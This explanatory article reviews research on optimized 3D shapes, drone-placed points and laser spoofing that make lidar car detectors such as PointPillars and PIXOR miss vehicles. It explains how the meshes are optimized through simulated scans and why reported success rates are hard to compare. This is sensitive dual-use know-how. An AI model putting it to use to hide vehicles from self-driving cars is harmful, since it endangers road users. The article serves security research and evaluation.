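# Optimized 3D shapes that lidar-based detectors fail to detect

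## How a lidar detector finds a car

A lidar detector is a neural network that finds objects in a laser scan. Many self-driving cars carry a lidar (light detection and ranging) sensor because it measures distance directly, which a single camera cannot do. The detector takes the measured points and outputs a 3D box around each car, pedestrian or cyclist, along with a confidence score. Since 2019, researchers have shown that an object's shape can make the detector fail. They optimize the shape on a computer until the detector misses the object, misses the vehicle carrying it, or gives it the wrong label. In some studies they then build the object and scan it with a real sensor. An adversarial shape is one optimized to make a detector err more than it does with an unoptimized object of similar size in the same place. Its effect depends on which points the sensor records and how the network turns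 them into boxes.

### From laser pulses to points

The lidar in most of these studies spins on the roof of a car. It holds a vertical stack of lasers, each fixed at a different vertical angle, that fire pulses as it turns. When a pulse hits a surface, some of the light comes back, and the sensor times the round trip. Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 m, and the surface is 30 m away. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), a survey of physical attacks on lidar, describes this direct time-of-flight design as the most common one today. The distance and the beam direction give one point in space, and all the points from a scan form the point cloud. For each point, the sensor also records how strongly the light came back, which is called intensity or reflectance.

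The Velodyne HDL-64E, a 64-laser sensor used in much of this literature, fires at around 2,000 horizontal and 60 vertical angles, according to *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019). It can therefore record up to about 120,000 points per turn, which is consistent with the roughly 100,000 that *PIXOR* (Yang, Luo and Urtasun, 2019) gives as typical. Each beam stops at the first surface it meets, so a scan holds no points behind a car and usually shows only the one or two sides of the car that face the sensor.

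Neighbouring beams spread apart as they travel. At 2,000 steps per turn, they are 0.18 degrees apart horizontally, or 3 cm at a distance of 10 m and 16 cm at 50 m. A single row across the back of a car 1.6 m wide therefore has about 50 points at 10 m and 10 at 50 m. The vertical gaps are much wider. Guesmi and Shafique list the Hesai XT32 with 32 lasers spread over 31 degrees, or one degree between rows if the spacing is even. At 50 m those rows are 87 cm apart, so one or two of them hit a car 1.5 m tall. The Velodyne VLS-128, with 128 lasers over 40 degrees, would put five or six rows on the same car. Because the gaps widen in both directions, the number of points on a surface falls roughly with the square of its distance.

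Detection accuracy falls with distance, as cars return fewer points. Yang and colleagues measured their detector on KITTI, a benchmark of recorded road scenes, using average precision, which combines how many of the real cars a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right, over all confidence thresholds. (Averaged over object classes, it becomes mean average precision, or mAP.) The detector scored 87.7 out of 100 for cars within 30 m, 60.1 between 30 and 50 m, and 21.6 between 50 and 70 m. It belonged to the first generation of such detectors, and later ones do better at long range, but the shortage of points comes from the geometry of the scan. The beam spacing also limits how much of the surface of a small, physically built adversarial object the scan records.

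### From points to boxes

Standard image networks expect a full grid of pixels, but a point cloud is an unordered list of points with mostly empty space between them. Much of a lidar detector's design goes into handling that difference. *PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) introduced a detector of the same name that does this simply enough to follow from start to finish.

For cars, the network keeps the points up to 70.4 m ahead and 40 m to either side, and divides the ground into a grid of 16 cm squares. Each square is the base of a pillar, a column that runs the full height of the scene. The grid has 220,000 squares, but a scan from the HDL-64E puts points in only 6,000 to 9,000 of them. Each point enters the network as nine numbers: its three coordinates, its reflectance, its offset from the average point in its pillar (three numbers) and its offset from the pillar's centre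 (two). A small network converts each point into 64 numbers, and the detector then takes the maximum of each number across the pillar's points, which gives one list of 64 for the pillar. A single point can therefore set any value in that list.

The detector puts these lists back in their places on the grid. The result is like an overhead photograph with 64 channels per pixel instead of red, green and blue, and a conventional 2D image network processes it at three resolutions. Each position in the network's output depends on points from a wide area around it, so an object on a car's roof can change what the network computes for the bonnet.

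At each grid position, the last layers start from template boxes the size of an average car (1.6 m wide, 3.9 m long and 1.5 m high) in two orientations. For every template, the network outputs a confidence score and a set of corrections to position, size and heading. A corrected template with its score is called a proposal. The final grid for cars has half the original resolution, so one scan yields around 110,000 proposals, nearly all of them over empty road or scenery.

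A car in clear view normally gets high scores from many overlapping proposals. Detectors first discard every box whose score falls below a threshold. They then keep the highest-scoring box, delete any other box that overlaps it too much, and repeat with the next highest, a procedure called non-maximum suppression. Detectors measure overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two boxes divided by their combined extent, which ranges from 0 for boxes that do not touch to 1 for identical ones. PointPillars uses an IoU limit of 0.5. The boxes left over are the detections. A car therefore vanishes completely only if every proposal over it scores below the threshold. If only the best box does, the next best takes its place.

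PointPillars is a one-stage detector, which goes from grid to final boxes in a single pass. A two-stage detector adds a network that collects the points or features inside each promising proposal, adjusts the box and scores it again. In *Voxel R-CNN*, Deng, Shi and colleagues (2020) tested how much this refinement helps. They took SECOND, a one-stage detector, and added a refinement stage that used only the overhead view. Average precision for cars of moderate difficulty rose from 78.6 to 79.3. PV-RCNN, a two-stage detector whose refinement also uses 3D structure, scored 83.7 in the same comparison. They attribute most of the advantage to keeping information about height and 3D form, and less to the extra pass.

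### What the network receives

The attacked detectors differ most in how they represent points before the main network processes them. Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) found in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* that this choice affects how vulnerable a detector is.

PIXOR, the detector of Yang and colleagues, divides the scene into 3D boxes called voxels, each 10 cm on a side. A voxel holds 1 if any point falls in it and 0 if none does. Thirty-five layers of voxels, stacked by height, form channels of an overhead image. Two more channels record points above and below the height range, and another records reflectance. A typical car covers 18 by 40 pixels. A point can move several centimetres inside its voxel without changing the input, but crossing a boundary can change two voxels at once. Tu and colleagues therefore also built a density version, in which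 each point adds to nearby voxels in proportion to how close it is to their centres. Its input changes smoothly as points move, which makes it easier to calculate how a shift in the points would change the score.

SECOND and Voxel R-CNN also use voxels, but they learn features for each voxel and process them with a 3D network before flattening the scene to an overhead view. Deng and colleagues report that fewer than 3% of the voxels in the 3D feature grid contain anything. SECOND predicts its final boxes from the overhead view, while Voxel R-CNN uses that view to propose boxes and then refines each one using the 3D voxels around it.

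*PointRCNN* (Shi, Wang and Li, 2018) works on the raw points without a grid. Its network labels each point as foreground or background and generates a small number of proposals from the foreground points. A second stage converts the points in each proposal to the box's own coordinates and corrects the box. PV-RCNN combines the two approaches by running a voxel network and also carrying features on a sample of key points. This makes it slower. Deng and colleagues found that moving information between voxels and points took almost half its running time.

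Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked five of these detectors in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* and reported each one's accuracy on undisturbed KITTI scans. The table shows these accuracies for cars of moderate difficulty, in 3D and in bird's-eye view (BEV), which compares only the boxes' footprints on the ground.

| Detector | Input to the main network | Stages | 3D mAP | BEV mAP |
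|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIXOR | occupancy voxels | one | – | – |
| PointPillars | learned pillar features | one | 77.6 | 86.8 |
| SECOND | learned voxel features | one | 81.8 | 88.7 |
| PointRCNN | raw points | two | 78.7 | 85.7 |
| PV-RCNN | voxels and key points | two | 84.4 | 88.9 |
| Voxel R-CNN | learned voxel features | two | 85.7 | 89.2 |

Baidu's Apollo, an open driving platform, does not fit the table well. Cao and colleagues attacked version 2.0, which combines a neural network with hand-written rules. The software uses a detailed map to discard points outside the area of interest, divides the rest into vertical cells and calculates eight fixed quantities for each: maximum height, mean height, the intensity of the highest point, mean intensity, the number of points, the cell's direction from the sensor, its distance from the sensor, and whether it is occupied. From these, the network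 predicts several properties of each cell, including the probability that it belongs to an obstacle and the offset to that obstacle's centre. Ordinary code then links cells with an obstacle probability above 0.5 into clusters and keeps those with an average confidence above 0.1 and more than three points. It fits a box to each remaining cluster and tracks it from frame to frame. The system can lose an object at any of these steps. Several of them also involve counting or taking a maximum, which blocks the usual way of computing an attack.

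### The KITTI benchmark

Most results on adversarial shapes use KITTI, a dataset that Andreas Geiger, Philip Lenz and Raquel Urtasun published in 2012. It pairs camera images with scans from an HDL-64E lidar. Labels are public for 7,481 scans, and the organizers withhold the labels for another 7,518 test scans. By convention, researchers split the labelled scans into 3,712 for training and 3,769 for validation, and attack studies report results on the validation scans. The annotators boxed only objects visible to the front camera, so detectors train on the part of each scan that falls inside the image, and the results cover only cars ahead of the sensor. Attack studies narrow the set further. For example, Cheng and colleagues kept only the 25,844 cars, out of 28,742, that had more than ten points on them.

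Tu and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues use a strict IoU threshold of 0.7 for cars. Two boxes of the template size that point the same way fall below it once one is shifted 69 cm lengthwise or 28 cm sideways. According to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), the newer nuScenes benchmark instead counts a car as found if the centres of the two boxes lie within a set distance on the ground, and averages over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m, because a sparse scan often cannot support an exact estimate of an object's extent. The nuScenes sensor has 32 beams, half as many as KITTI's. A box that is 80 cm too far forward counts as a miss on KITTI and a hit at three of the four nuScenes limits.

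### Adversarial examples, and why stickers do not carry over

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a neural network gives a wrong answer. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first described the effect in 2013, when they found that changes to a photograph too faint for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel it. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to increase the error. To do this, the attacker follows the gradient, which gives for each pixel how much the error would grow if that pixel changed slightly. An image has so many pixels that tiny changes, each chosen to increase the error, add up to a large effect. Computing the gradient requires full access to the network, which is called the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit inputs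 and observe outputs, and has to search by trial and error.

Camera-based networks can also be fooled by changes to physical objects. Ivan Evtimov and colleagues printed stickers that made a network misread a stop sign. A lidar is far less vulnerable to this, as Cao and colleagues point out, because it supplies its own light and measures when that light returns. A sticker on a car door doesn't change how far the pulse travels, so the point lands in the same place. However, paint can change how much of an infrared pulse comes back, and PIXOR, PointPillars and Apollo all take this reflectance as an input. Cao and colleagues thought it unclear whether methods designed for images in natural light could exploit it.

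To move the points, an attacker has to change the surface they land on, and the points can shift only along the fixed beams that strike the object. Tu and colleagues note that many point clouds an attacker could create on a computer could never come from a real sensor. Other physical attacks avoid this restriction by firing lasers at the sensor to create false points or by placing reflective objects in the scene.

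### Detectors in 2026

The detectors in the table date from 2018 to 2020 and are still used in research. *OpenBox* (2025), a method for labelling scans automatically, trains Voxel R-CNN, PointRCNN and CenterPoint (2021) to test its labels. But the leading systems are now newer, and the benchmarks have changed too. *GhostPoint* (2026), on pre-training lidar networks, reports results on nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, whose labels cover the full circle around the car.

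*STELLAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector from the robotaxi company Waymo. It sorts lidar points into sparse voxels and works in bird's-eye view, as SECOND and Voxel R-CNN do, but replaces most of the convolutions with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. The transformer processes only the occupied parts of the scene, in local windows. The detector predicts objects from their centres, as CenterPoint does, without template boxes. It combines four successive frames and adds camera, radar and map data. The largest version has 483 million parameters and was trained on 50 million driving examples, compared with the few thousand scans in KITTI.

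Li and colleagues list scores on Waymo's validation set, using a version of average precision that also penalizes heading errors and includes the harder objects. PointPillars scores 57.8, CenterPoint 70.1, SAFDNet (a lidar detector from 2024) 77.1 and their own system 80.2, though the last score is not directly comparable because their system uses extra sensors and private training data. A smaller version of it scored 74.9 with lidar alone, 75.7 with cameras added and 76.1 with the map as well, which suggests that most of the accuracy still comes from lidar. A shape that corrupts the lidar input would therefore affect the main source of a modern detector's accuracy. However, it would have to work over several frames and against a network with far more training, and most of the attacks on the older detectors in the table faced neither condition.

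## What counts as hiding an object

A lidar detector sometimes misses a car that carries no optimized shape, for example because the car is far away, half hidden behind another one, or carrying luggage of a kind that was rare in the training data. To attribute a miss to an optimized shape, researchers have to rule out such causes and define what counts as a miss. The main studies do this in different ways, but most report the result as a percentage called the attack success rate.

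### What makes a shape adversarial

Cheng and colleagues give the most formal definition. They take a mesh, a surface made of triangles and described by the positions of its corners (vertices), and place it in a recorded scan at a chosen position and orientation. A simulation then calculates where the laser beams would hit it. The adversarial mesh is the one that minimizes a misdetection loss, a number that falls as the detector gets worse at finding the car, summed over many scans. The mesh must also be physically feasible, which in practice means limiting its size and penalizing jagged surfaces. The optimizer mainly moves the vertices, though in the original rooftop attack by Tu and colleagues it could also slide the whole mesh by up to 10 cm.

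This definition covers how an object was made but not how well it works, and an optimizer can return a poor mesh. When Cheng and colleagues ran the method of Tu and colleagues against PV-RCNN, the resulting mesh cut the detector's BEV mAP by 2.3%, while the sphere from which the optimization started cut it by 6.5%. Only the mesh is adversarial under the formal definition, although the sphere reduced detection performance more. The definition therefore also needs a comparison with an unoptimized object of similar size.

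The sensor correctly measures the distance to each point on an adversarial shape, and the error arises in the network. In most of the simulated tests, only geometry can contribute to the error, because Tu and colleagues attacked versions of the detectors that take no intensity input, and Cheng and colleagues set the intensity of every point to zero. Tu and colleagues also added the object's points to the recorded scan without removing any of the car's, so the object could not hide the car by blocking the lidar's view of it.

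### Lasers, dark surfaces and drones

Other physical attacks on lidar change the scan without using an optimized surface. Guesmi and Shafique describe spoofing attacks, in which a device picks up the sensor's pulses and fires back its own, timed to look like echoes, so that the sensor records points where no surface exists. The false points must lie along the sensor's fixed vertical angles, current equipment can place them only within about 10 degrees horizontally, and someone must keep the laser aimed at a moving car. An adversarial shape needs no electronics and no aiming once it is in place.

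A surface that absorbs infrared light, or reflects it away from the sensor, removes points from the scan, so even a perfect network would have less data to work with. A physical object shaped to fool the detector can also lose points this way, because a steeply tilted face may return too little light for the sensor to register. The simulations above exclude this effect because they record a point wherever a beam meets the mesh.

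Ordinary objects at chosen positions are harder to tell apart from adversarial shapes, because they too add real points near the car. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Use Arbitrary Objects to Attack LiDAR Perception in Autonomous Driving?*, searched for places around a car where any reflecting object would make the detector fail. They ran black-box attacks, mostly against PIXOR, on 200 KITTI scans with one target car in each. For each car, the search tried sets of 20 to 50 random locations in a 4 m by 4 m by 1 m volume above it, adding one point at each location, and recorded the highest confidence score among the proposals that still overlapped the car. It kept the sets that lowered this score the most, then discarded the locations that contributed least.

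In the final test, Zhu, Miao and colleagues put four random points within 20 cm of each remaining location. With 50 locations per trial, the attack hid 93% of the cars, using five locations on average. Over half of the hidden cars needed no more than two locations. They also tested the attack outdoors with two drones hovering above a parked car. Each drone returned only three to five points, and the detector missed the car in 88.5% of 801 scans.

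Zhu, Miao and colleagues moved the clusters and changed their size to show that position mattered and shape didn't. Shifting the clusters by up to 40 cm barely altered the result. They also re-ran the rooftop attack of Tu and colleagues on the same 200 scans. It hid 77% of the cars with the mesh intact and in place, but only 43% after a 15 cm shift and 54% after a 5 cm distortion of the mesh's surface. The same shift lowered the position attack's rate from 82% to 78%, and the same distortion left it at 82%. This is good evidence that the two attacks work differently. The comparison may still be unfair to the mesh, because Zhu, Miao and colleagues give its size as 0.7 m by 0.7 m by 0.5 m, whereas Cheng and colleagues treat the same numbers as radii. If they are radii, the original object was twice as large in every direction.

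Zhu, Miao and colleagues also mapped where points around a car lower its score. The effective places cluster around the car's edges, and the centre of the roof matters less. They think points near the edges distort the outline the network uses to recognize a car. Points in the least effective places slightly raised the score, so a control with clutter there would make almost any object look effective by comparison.

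Guesmi and Shafique classify this attack under reflective objects. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), whose *AE-Morpher* method rebuilds adversarial objects so that a real lidar scans them more reliably, treat it as a separate category alongside laser spoofing and adversarial objects. Their classification is more useful here because the drones need no special reflectivity, and any object that returns a few points would work.

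### The plain-shape baseline

A mesh on a car roof adds lidar points above the car, and any points there may lower the detector's score for the car. Part of the mesh's effect could therefore come from its position and size alone. Repeating the test with an unoptimized object of the same size in the same position would measure that part, and only the effect beyond that baseline is evidence that the optimization helped.

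The raw rate can be badly misleading because some objects hide many cars even before they are optimized. Tu and colleagues tested everyday objects on car roofs, before and after an optimization that moved each vertex by at most 3 cm. An ordinary canoe hid 26.9% of the cars that PIXOR had found without it, more than the 23.3% hidden by an optimized chair. Optimization raised the chair's rate by 9 points, from 14.1%, and the canoe's by 33 points. A couch gained 45 points, from 23.3% to 68.6%.

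The baseline depends on which unoptimized object is used. Six such objects, which differ in height, length and bulk, hid between 14.1% and 26.9% of the cars. A sphere is the usual control because the optimization starts from one. Tu and colleagues found that their starting sphere had little effect on the version of PIXOR with smoothed input, but Cheng and colleagues later found that a plain sphere had larger effects on several other detectors. When they moved their test from KITTI to scans from a driving simulator, the sphere was more effective than every optimized mesh on PV-RCNN and SECOND.

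A fair control would match the size of the finished object, not just the starting one, because the optimizer can enlarge it. A round object that just fits inside a square covers 79% of the square's area, so if the vertices can move anywhere within the square, the footprint can grow by up to 27% without changing the stated dimensions. This could matter, because Cheng and colleagues found that meshes with a larger footprint consistently did better in BEV against detectors they were not optimized for.

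Physical tests include controls less often. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues put a plain piece of cardboard on the roof of a car and drove a lidar towards it, and the detector found the car throughout. With a shaped cardboard object in the same conditions, the detector missed the car in 71.4% of the scans. The difference is clear, but the test used only one control object and one car.

Running the same test with no object is also useful, because it shows how much of the failure was there from the start. In one of Cheng and colleagues' simulated driving scenarios, the car with the detector has to overtake another to keep following a third. In that scenario, PointPillars had an mAP of only 0.35 with nothing on the roof, compared with 0.36 with a plain sphere and 0.23 with the optimized meshes.

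### When a box counts as a miss

Detectors rarely fail completely. The network may produce no confident box near the car, which Cheng and colleagues call misrecognition, or a confident box in slightly the wrong place, which they call mislocalization. A test with a strict IoU threshold counts both as the same failure.

At an IoU threshold of 0.7, a predicted box can be off by about 70 cm lengthwise before a 4 m long car counts as missed. If the box has the right size and orientation but is shifted lengthwise by d metres, width and height cancel out. The IoU is then the length of the overlap divided by the total length the two boxes span, or (4 − d) / (4 + d). A shift of 70 cm gives 3.3 / 4.7, or 0.702, and the car counts as found. A shift of 71 cm gives 0.699, and the car counts as missed, even though the detector still reports a car-sized obstacle less than a metre from the car's true position.

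Smaller errors can combine to give the same result. If the car is 1.6 m wide, a box that is 40 cm off lengthwise and 15 cm off sideways has an IoU of 0.69. A box with the right centre and size fails if its heading is wrong by about 17 degrees. At an IoU threshold of 0.7, all of these would count towards the success rate as much as a car that was not detected at all.

Guesmi and Shafique treat a displaced box as a separate kind of attack result, "translation", where the detector misses the true car and reports a false one nearby. They point out that a box too close to the sensor may trigger emergency braking, while one too far away may lead to a collision. The IoU is the same in both cases.

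Because their success rate depends on the threshold, Tu and colleagues also plotted recall (the share of real cars the detector finds) over a range of IoU thresholds. Such a curve helps distinguish the two failures. If recall drops sharply at 0.7 but stays high at 0.3, the object is mostly pushing boxes out of place, whereas if recall falls at every threshold, the detector is no longer outputting the boxes.

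Zhu, Miao and colleagues used a stricter rule in their attack, counting a car as hidden only if no box with an IoU above 0.1 scored above the confidence threshold. A correctly sized box on the 4 m car would have to shift almost 3.3 m lengthwise before its IoU fell below 0.1. Their rule therefore excludes the 71 cm case and comes closer to what most people would call an invisible car.

### Height and the bird's-eye view

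The choice between 3D boxes and BEV footprints also matters. Suppose a car is 1.5 m tall and carries an object that rises 70 cm above its roof. The detector gets the car's footprint exactly right but draws the box up to the top of the object, making it 2.2 m tall. The BEV IoU is 1, but the 3D IoU is 1.5 / 2.2, or 0.68, so the car counts as missed at a threshold of 0.7. Any box taller than about 2.14 m would also fail.

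Smaller errors in different dimensions also combine. A box that is 35 cm too far forward and 35 cm too tall has an IoU of 0.84 in BEV and 0.69 in 3D. For upright boxes, 3D IoU can never exceed BEV IoU because it counts the same footprint error plus any error in height.

Cheng and colleagues found that their attacks reduced 3D accuracy more than BEV accuracy, by over 15 percentage points for PointPillars and Voxel R-CNN and by about 10 for PointRCNN. Stretched boxes are probably one reason, though this is an inference from the geometry that would need to be checked against the heights of the predicted boxes. Their test with a plain sphere offers some support. On PointPillars, the sphere cut 3D mAP by 26.3% and BEV mAP by 7.1%, a gap of 19 points, compared with 21 for an optimized mesh. Since the unoptimized sphere produced nearly the whole gap, the gap likely comes from having something on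 the roof. On PointRCNN, optimization roughly doubled the gap from 5 to 11 points, so the presence of an object on the roof can't fully explain it there.

A detection box that also encloses the rooftop object is not a serious failure for a self-driving car, which needs to avoid the cargo too. The bird's-eye-view (BEV) figure is usually the more informative of the two for judging whether a shape hides a car.

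### Why the percentages cannot be compared

Tu and colleagues report the share of vehicles found before the attack that the detector no longer finds at IoU 0.7 in BEV. Cheng and colleagues report the relative drop in mAP when the object is added, so a detector whose mAP falls from 80 to 60 gives a success rate of 25%. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues drive a simulated lidar towards a car and report the share of frames (single scans) in which the detector misses the car. The table compares these measures with the rule that Zhu, Miao and colleagues used in their digital tests.

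| Measure | What goes into the count | Divided by | Box test | Confidence cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost detections | cars found before, missed after | cars found before | IoU 0.7, BEV | none stated |
| Relative fall in mAP | lost cars, misplaced boxes and false boxes | mAP without the object | IoU 0.7, BEV and 3D | averages over all scores |
| Missed frames on an approach | scans in which the detector misses the car | all scans on the approach | none stated | none stated for this test |
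| Hidden targets | scans with no confident box near the car | all test scans | IoU above 0.1 | 0.7 |

The share of detections lost and the drop in average precision can differ, but they match in this invented example. A detector finds 90 of 100 cars and reports no false boxes, which gives it an average precision of 0.90. If an object makes it miss 30 of those cars, it loses 33% of its detections, and its average precision also falls by 33%, to 0.60.

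The detector could also still find all 90 cars but report 30 false boxes, perhaps around the objects themselves, with higher scores than any real car. Its precision would then peak at 75%, when it had listed all 90 cars among its 120 boxes. Its average precision would drop to 0.675, which is a 25% success rate on the relative measure even though the objects hid no cars.

An attack can hide every car without changing average precision. If every car's score drops from 0.9 to 0.2 and no false box outranks a real one, average precision stays the same because it depends only on the order of the scores. But a driving system that ignores boxes under 0.3 would discard every box.

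The two rates also have different denominators. Suppose a detector misses 10 of 100 frames without the adversarial object and 50 more with it. The missed-frame rate is 60 of 100, or 60%, while the share of lost detections is 50 of 90, or 56%. The difference is small here, but for the same share of lost detections, it grows as the detector misses more frames without the object.

The missed-frame rate also depends on where the drive starts. In the simulated tests of Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, the same object had a rate of 54.7% on an approach from 10 m and 71.9% on one from 20 m, because the longer drive added distant frames. In the drone tests of Zhu, Miao and colleagues, the detector missed the car in about 80% of the scans taken from 5 to 10 m away and in almost all of those taken from beyond 20 m. They drove from 30 m to 5 m, whereas the cardboard test started at 12 m, so the 88.5% and the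 71.4% are averages over different distances.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues compare their 83% success rate with the 74% that the other paper's position attack reached on PointPillars, and conclude that their method is better by 9 points. The 83% is the share of 100 optimized objects that worked in their simulator. The 74% is the share of 100 KITTI cars for which the position attack found a working set of positions. The two rates measure different things on different data, so the 9-point difference means very little.

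The survival rate in their paper is also easy to misread. For each of two detectors, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues generated 200 objects that hid the car in a digital test at 15 m, then checked how many still hid it in the more realistic simulator. The denominator excludes objects that never worked, so a survival rate of 84% measures how well working objects carry over, not how often an attempt to make one succeeds.

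### Confidence thresholds

Most of these measures depend on a confidence threshold, which varies widely between studies. In their tests with a stationary lidar, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues used 0.1 for PointPillars and 0.3 for PointRCNN, the default values in the published code. Cheng and colleagues used 0.4 in their simulated driving scenarios. Zhu, Miao and colleagues used 0.7 for PIXOR. A car whose highest-scoring box drops from 0.9 to 0.5 would count as hidden at 0.7 but detected at the other thresholds.

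The rule of Zhu, Miao and colleagues looks like the strictest definition because it allows no overlapping box, but it doesn't count a box with a score of 0.65, which makes it easier to satisfy. Whether it is harder or easier to meet than a simple IoU test at a low threshold depends on the distribution of scores.

Confidence thresholds aren't directly comparable between detectors, because networks distribute their scores differently. A 0.7 from PIXOR need not mean the same as a 0.7 from PointPillars. Lowering the threshold finds more cars but also produces more false boxes. A fairer comparison would set each detector's threshold to give the same rate of false boxes, then count the cars each one misses.

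### Single scans and whole approaches

A car approaching another scans it many times, and detectors often miss a car in a single scan even without an attack. Trackers, which link detections from frame to frame, exist partly to bridge such gaps. The studies on KITTI score each scan separately, which makes sense for testing a network but gives little indication of how long a car would stay hidden.

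The missed-frame rate reflects driving more closely, but it leaves out the order of the misses. The rate is 50% if a detector misses every second frame of a drive, and also if it finds the car throughout the first half and misses it throughout the second. A tracker that tolerates one empty frame would keep the car in the first case and lose it in the second. The longest unbroken run of misses, and the distance at which it ends, would distinguish the two cases.

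A high frame count can also make a test look larger than it is. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues recorded one frame every 13 cm, or about 140 on the drive from 20 m to 2 m. A lidar that turns ten times a second, like the one used for KITTI, would record at that spacing if the car moved at 1.3 m/s, a walking pace. At 50 km/h, the car covers 1.4 m between scans and records only about 13 over the same stretch. Frames 13 cm apart also show nearly the same scene, so 140 of them are much weaker evidence than 140 separate cars. Tu and colleagues, by comparison, evaluated their objects on 6,544 labelled vehicles, each in a single scan.

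## How a shape is turned into a simulated lidar scan

Tu and colleagues tested their objects on vehicles from KITTI lidar recordings. The vehicles weren't carrying the objects when they were recorded, so Tu and colleagues calculated where the beams would have landed and added those points to the recordings. Optimizing a shape depends on this kind of simulation because the shape can change thousands of times, and nobody can build and scan an object at every step. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, give the same reason for simulating both sensors in MSF-ADV, their method for making an object that neither a camera network nor a lidar network detects.

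The simulation is a chain of calculations. The mesh's vertices determine where each beam lands, these points form the object's point cloud, the point cloud fills the detector's voxels or pillars, and the network turns those into boxes and scores. A misdetection loss then reduces the scores to one number. To improve the shape, the optimizer needs the gradient of this loss with respect to every vertex, which the chain rule gives as a product with one factor for each step. *RenderBender* (2024), a survey of attacks that work through simulated sensors, gives this product for camera images, with factors from the loss to the pixels, from the pixels to the direction each triangle faces, and from those directions to the vertices. For lidar, the factors run from the loss to the contents of the voxels or pillars, from those contents to the points, and from the points to the vertices.

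A differentiable renderer is a simulated lidar that supplies the last of these factors, the derivative of the scan with respect to the shape. If any factor is zero, the whole product is zero and the optimizer has no direction to follow. This happens at the object's outline and where the detector sorts points into cells.

### Choosing the beams

A simulated beam is a straight line that leaves the sensor in a fixed direction. Cao and colleagues took their directions from a recorded road scan for LiDAR-Adv, their 2019 method for making objects that Apollo misses or mislabels. Dividing a point's coordinates by its distance from the sensor gives an arrow of length 1 along the beam that produced it. A point 3 m ahead and 4 m to the side is 5 m away, so its beam has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). They preferred recorded directions to those on a data sheet because the recorded ones include the irregularities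 of a real sensor. (The paper names two scanners: a Riegl VMX-1HA in the description of the method, and a Velodyne HDL-64E in the description of the experiments.)

However, a recorded scan contains only the beams that came back, so it has no direction to reuse for a beam that passed over the traffic into the sky. This matters little for a small object on the road, where nearly every beam aimed at the object would otherwise hit the road or something behind it. It matters more for an object on a car roof, where the beams run almost level and can pass over the traffic into the sky. Tu and colleagues put their objects on roofs and generated the beam directions from the HDL-64E's specification, casting only the beams near the mesh.

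Cheng and colleagues simulated only the top 10 rows of that sensor, from 2 degrees above the horizontal to about 2.2 degrees below it. The KITTI lidar sits 1.73 m above the road, so these rows cover heights from 1.35 to 2.08 m at a distance of 10 m, and from 0.97 to 2.43 m at 20 m. Both ranges include the roof of a car 1.5 m tall. But at 10 m, the top of an object that rises 70 cm above that roof is higher than the highest beam, so the sensor doesn't record it.

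At 20 m, the rows are about 14 cm apart and the points along a row about 6 cm apart, so only about 30 beams hit a rounded object 70 cm wide and 50 cm tall. The usual starting mesh, a sphere with 162 vertices, has 320 triangles, and about half of them face the sensor. In any one scan, beams therefore miss most of these triangles, and a vertex has a gradient of zero if no beam hits any of its triangles. Optimizing over many scans at different distances and angles spreads the changes over more of the surface.

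### From a vertex to a point

To find where a beam meets the mesh, Tu and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues use a method that Tomas Möller and Ben Trumbore published in 1997. It relies on the fact that every place on a triangle is a weighted average of the three corners, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Every place on the beam is a distance *t* times the beam's direction **r**. Where the two meet,

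*t* **r** = *w*₁**v**₁ + *w*₂**v**₂ + *w*₃**v**₃,

where **v**₁, **v**₂ and **v**₃ are the corners and *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ their weights. This is one equation for each of the three coordinates. The unknowns are the distance and two of the weights, since the third weight is whatever remains of 1. If a weight comes out negative, the beam misses the triangle, and if the distance is negative, the triangle is behind the sensor. When a beam crosses several triangles, the simulation keeps the nearest crossing.

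Suppose a beam runs along the x axis towards a triangle 10 m away that squarely faces the sensor. One corner is 10 cm above the beam. The other two are 10 cm below it, one 10 cm to the left and one 10 cm to the right. The beam hits the triangle at a point where the top corner has a weight of 0.5 and the lower corners have 0.25 each. If the top corner moves 2 cm directly away from the sensor, the beam hits the triangle at 10.01 m, so the point moves 1 cm, half as far as the corner. Moving one of the lower corners by 2 cm instead would move the point by 0.5 cm.

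A sideways move can shift the point too, but only if the surface is slanted. In general, when a vertex with weight *w* moves by a small amount **δ**, the point slides along its beam by

*w* (**n** · **δ**) / (**n** · **r**),

where **n** is the direction perpendicular to the triangle. If the triangle faces the beam squarely, moving the top corner 2 cm sideways has no effect on the distance. If the surface is turned 45 degrees in that direction, the same move shifts the point by 1 cm, and at 80 degrees by 5.7 cm. The simulated points are therefore most sensitive on steeply slanted faces, which are also the faces most likely to return too little light to a real sensor.

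### Beams that start or stop hitting the object

The formula holds only while a beam keeps hitting the same triangle. Suppose a beam passes 1 cm above the top of the object and lands on a wall 20 m behind it. If the top vertex rises by 2 cm, the beam hits the object, and the point jumps 20 m towards the sensor. But the gradient for this beam was zero, because the object's triangles played no part in calculating where it landed. The opposite error affects beams just inside the outline, where the gradient describes a point sliding by a few millimetres, although a slightly larger change to the shape would make the beam miss the object.

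Automatic differentiation, the standard technique for computing a program's gradients with the chain rule, can't fill this gap because it follows the path the program took and leaves out the jump to a different path. *Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019) solves this problem for images by sampling points along the triangle edges and calculating their contribution separately. *Rasterized Edge Gradients* (2024) describes this kind of ray tracing as principled but often too slow for tasks that need many optimization steps. Faster renderers soften the edges instead. The survey *Differentiable Rendering* (2020) explains that in one of these, Soft Rasterizer, each triangle contributes to a pixel's colour with a probability that depends partly on its distance from the pixel, so the outline becomes a gradual blend.

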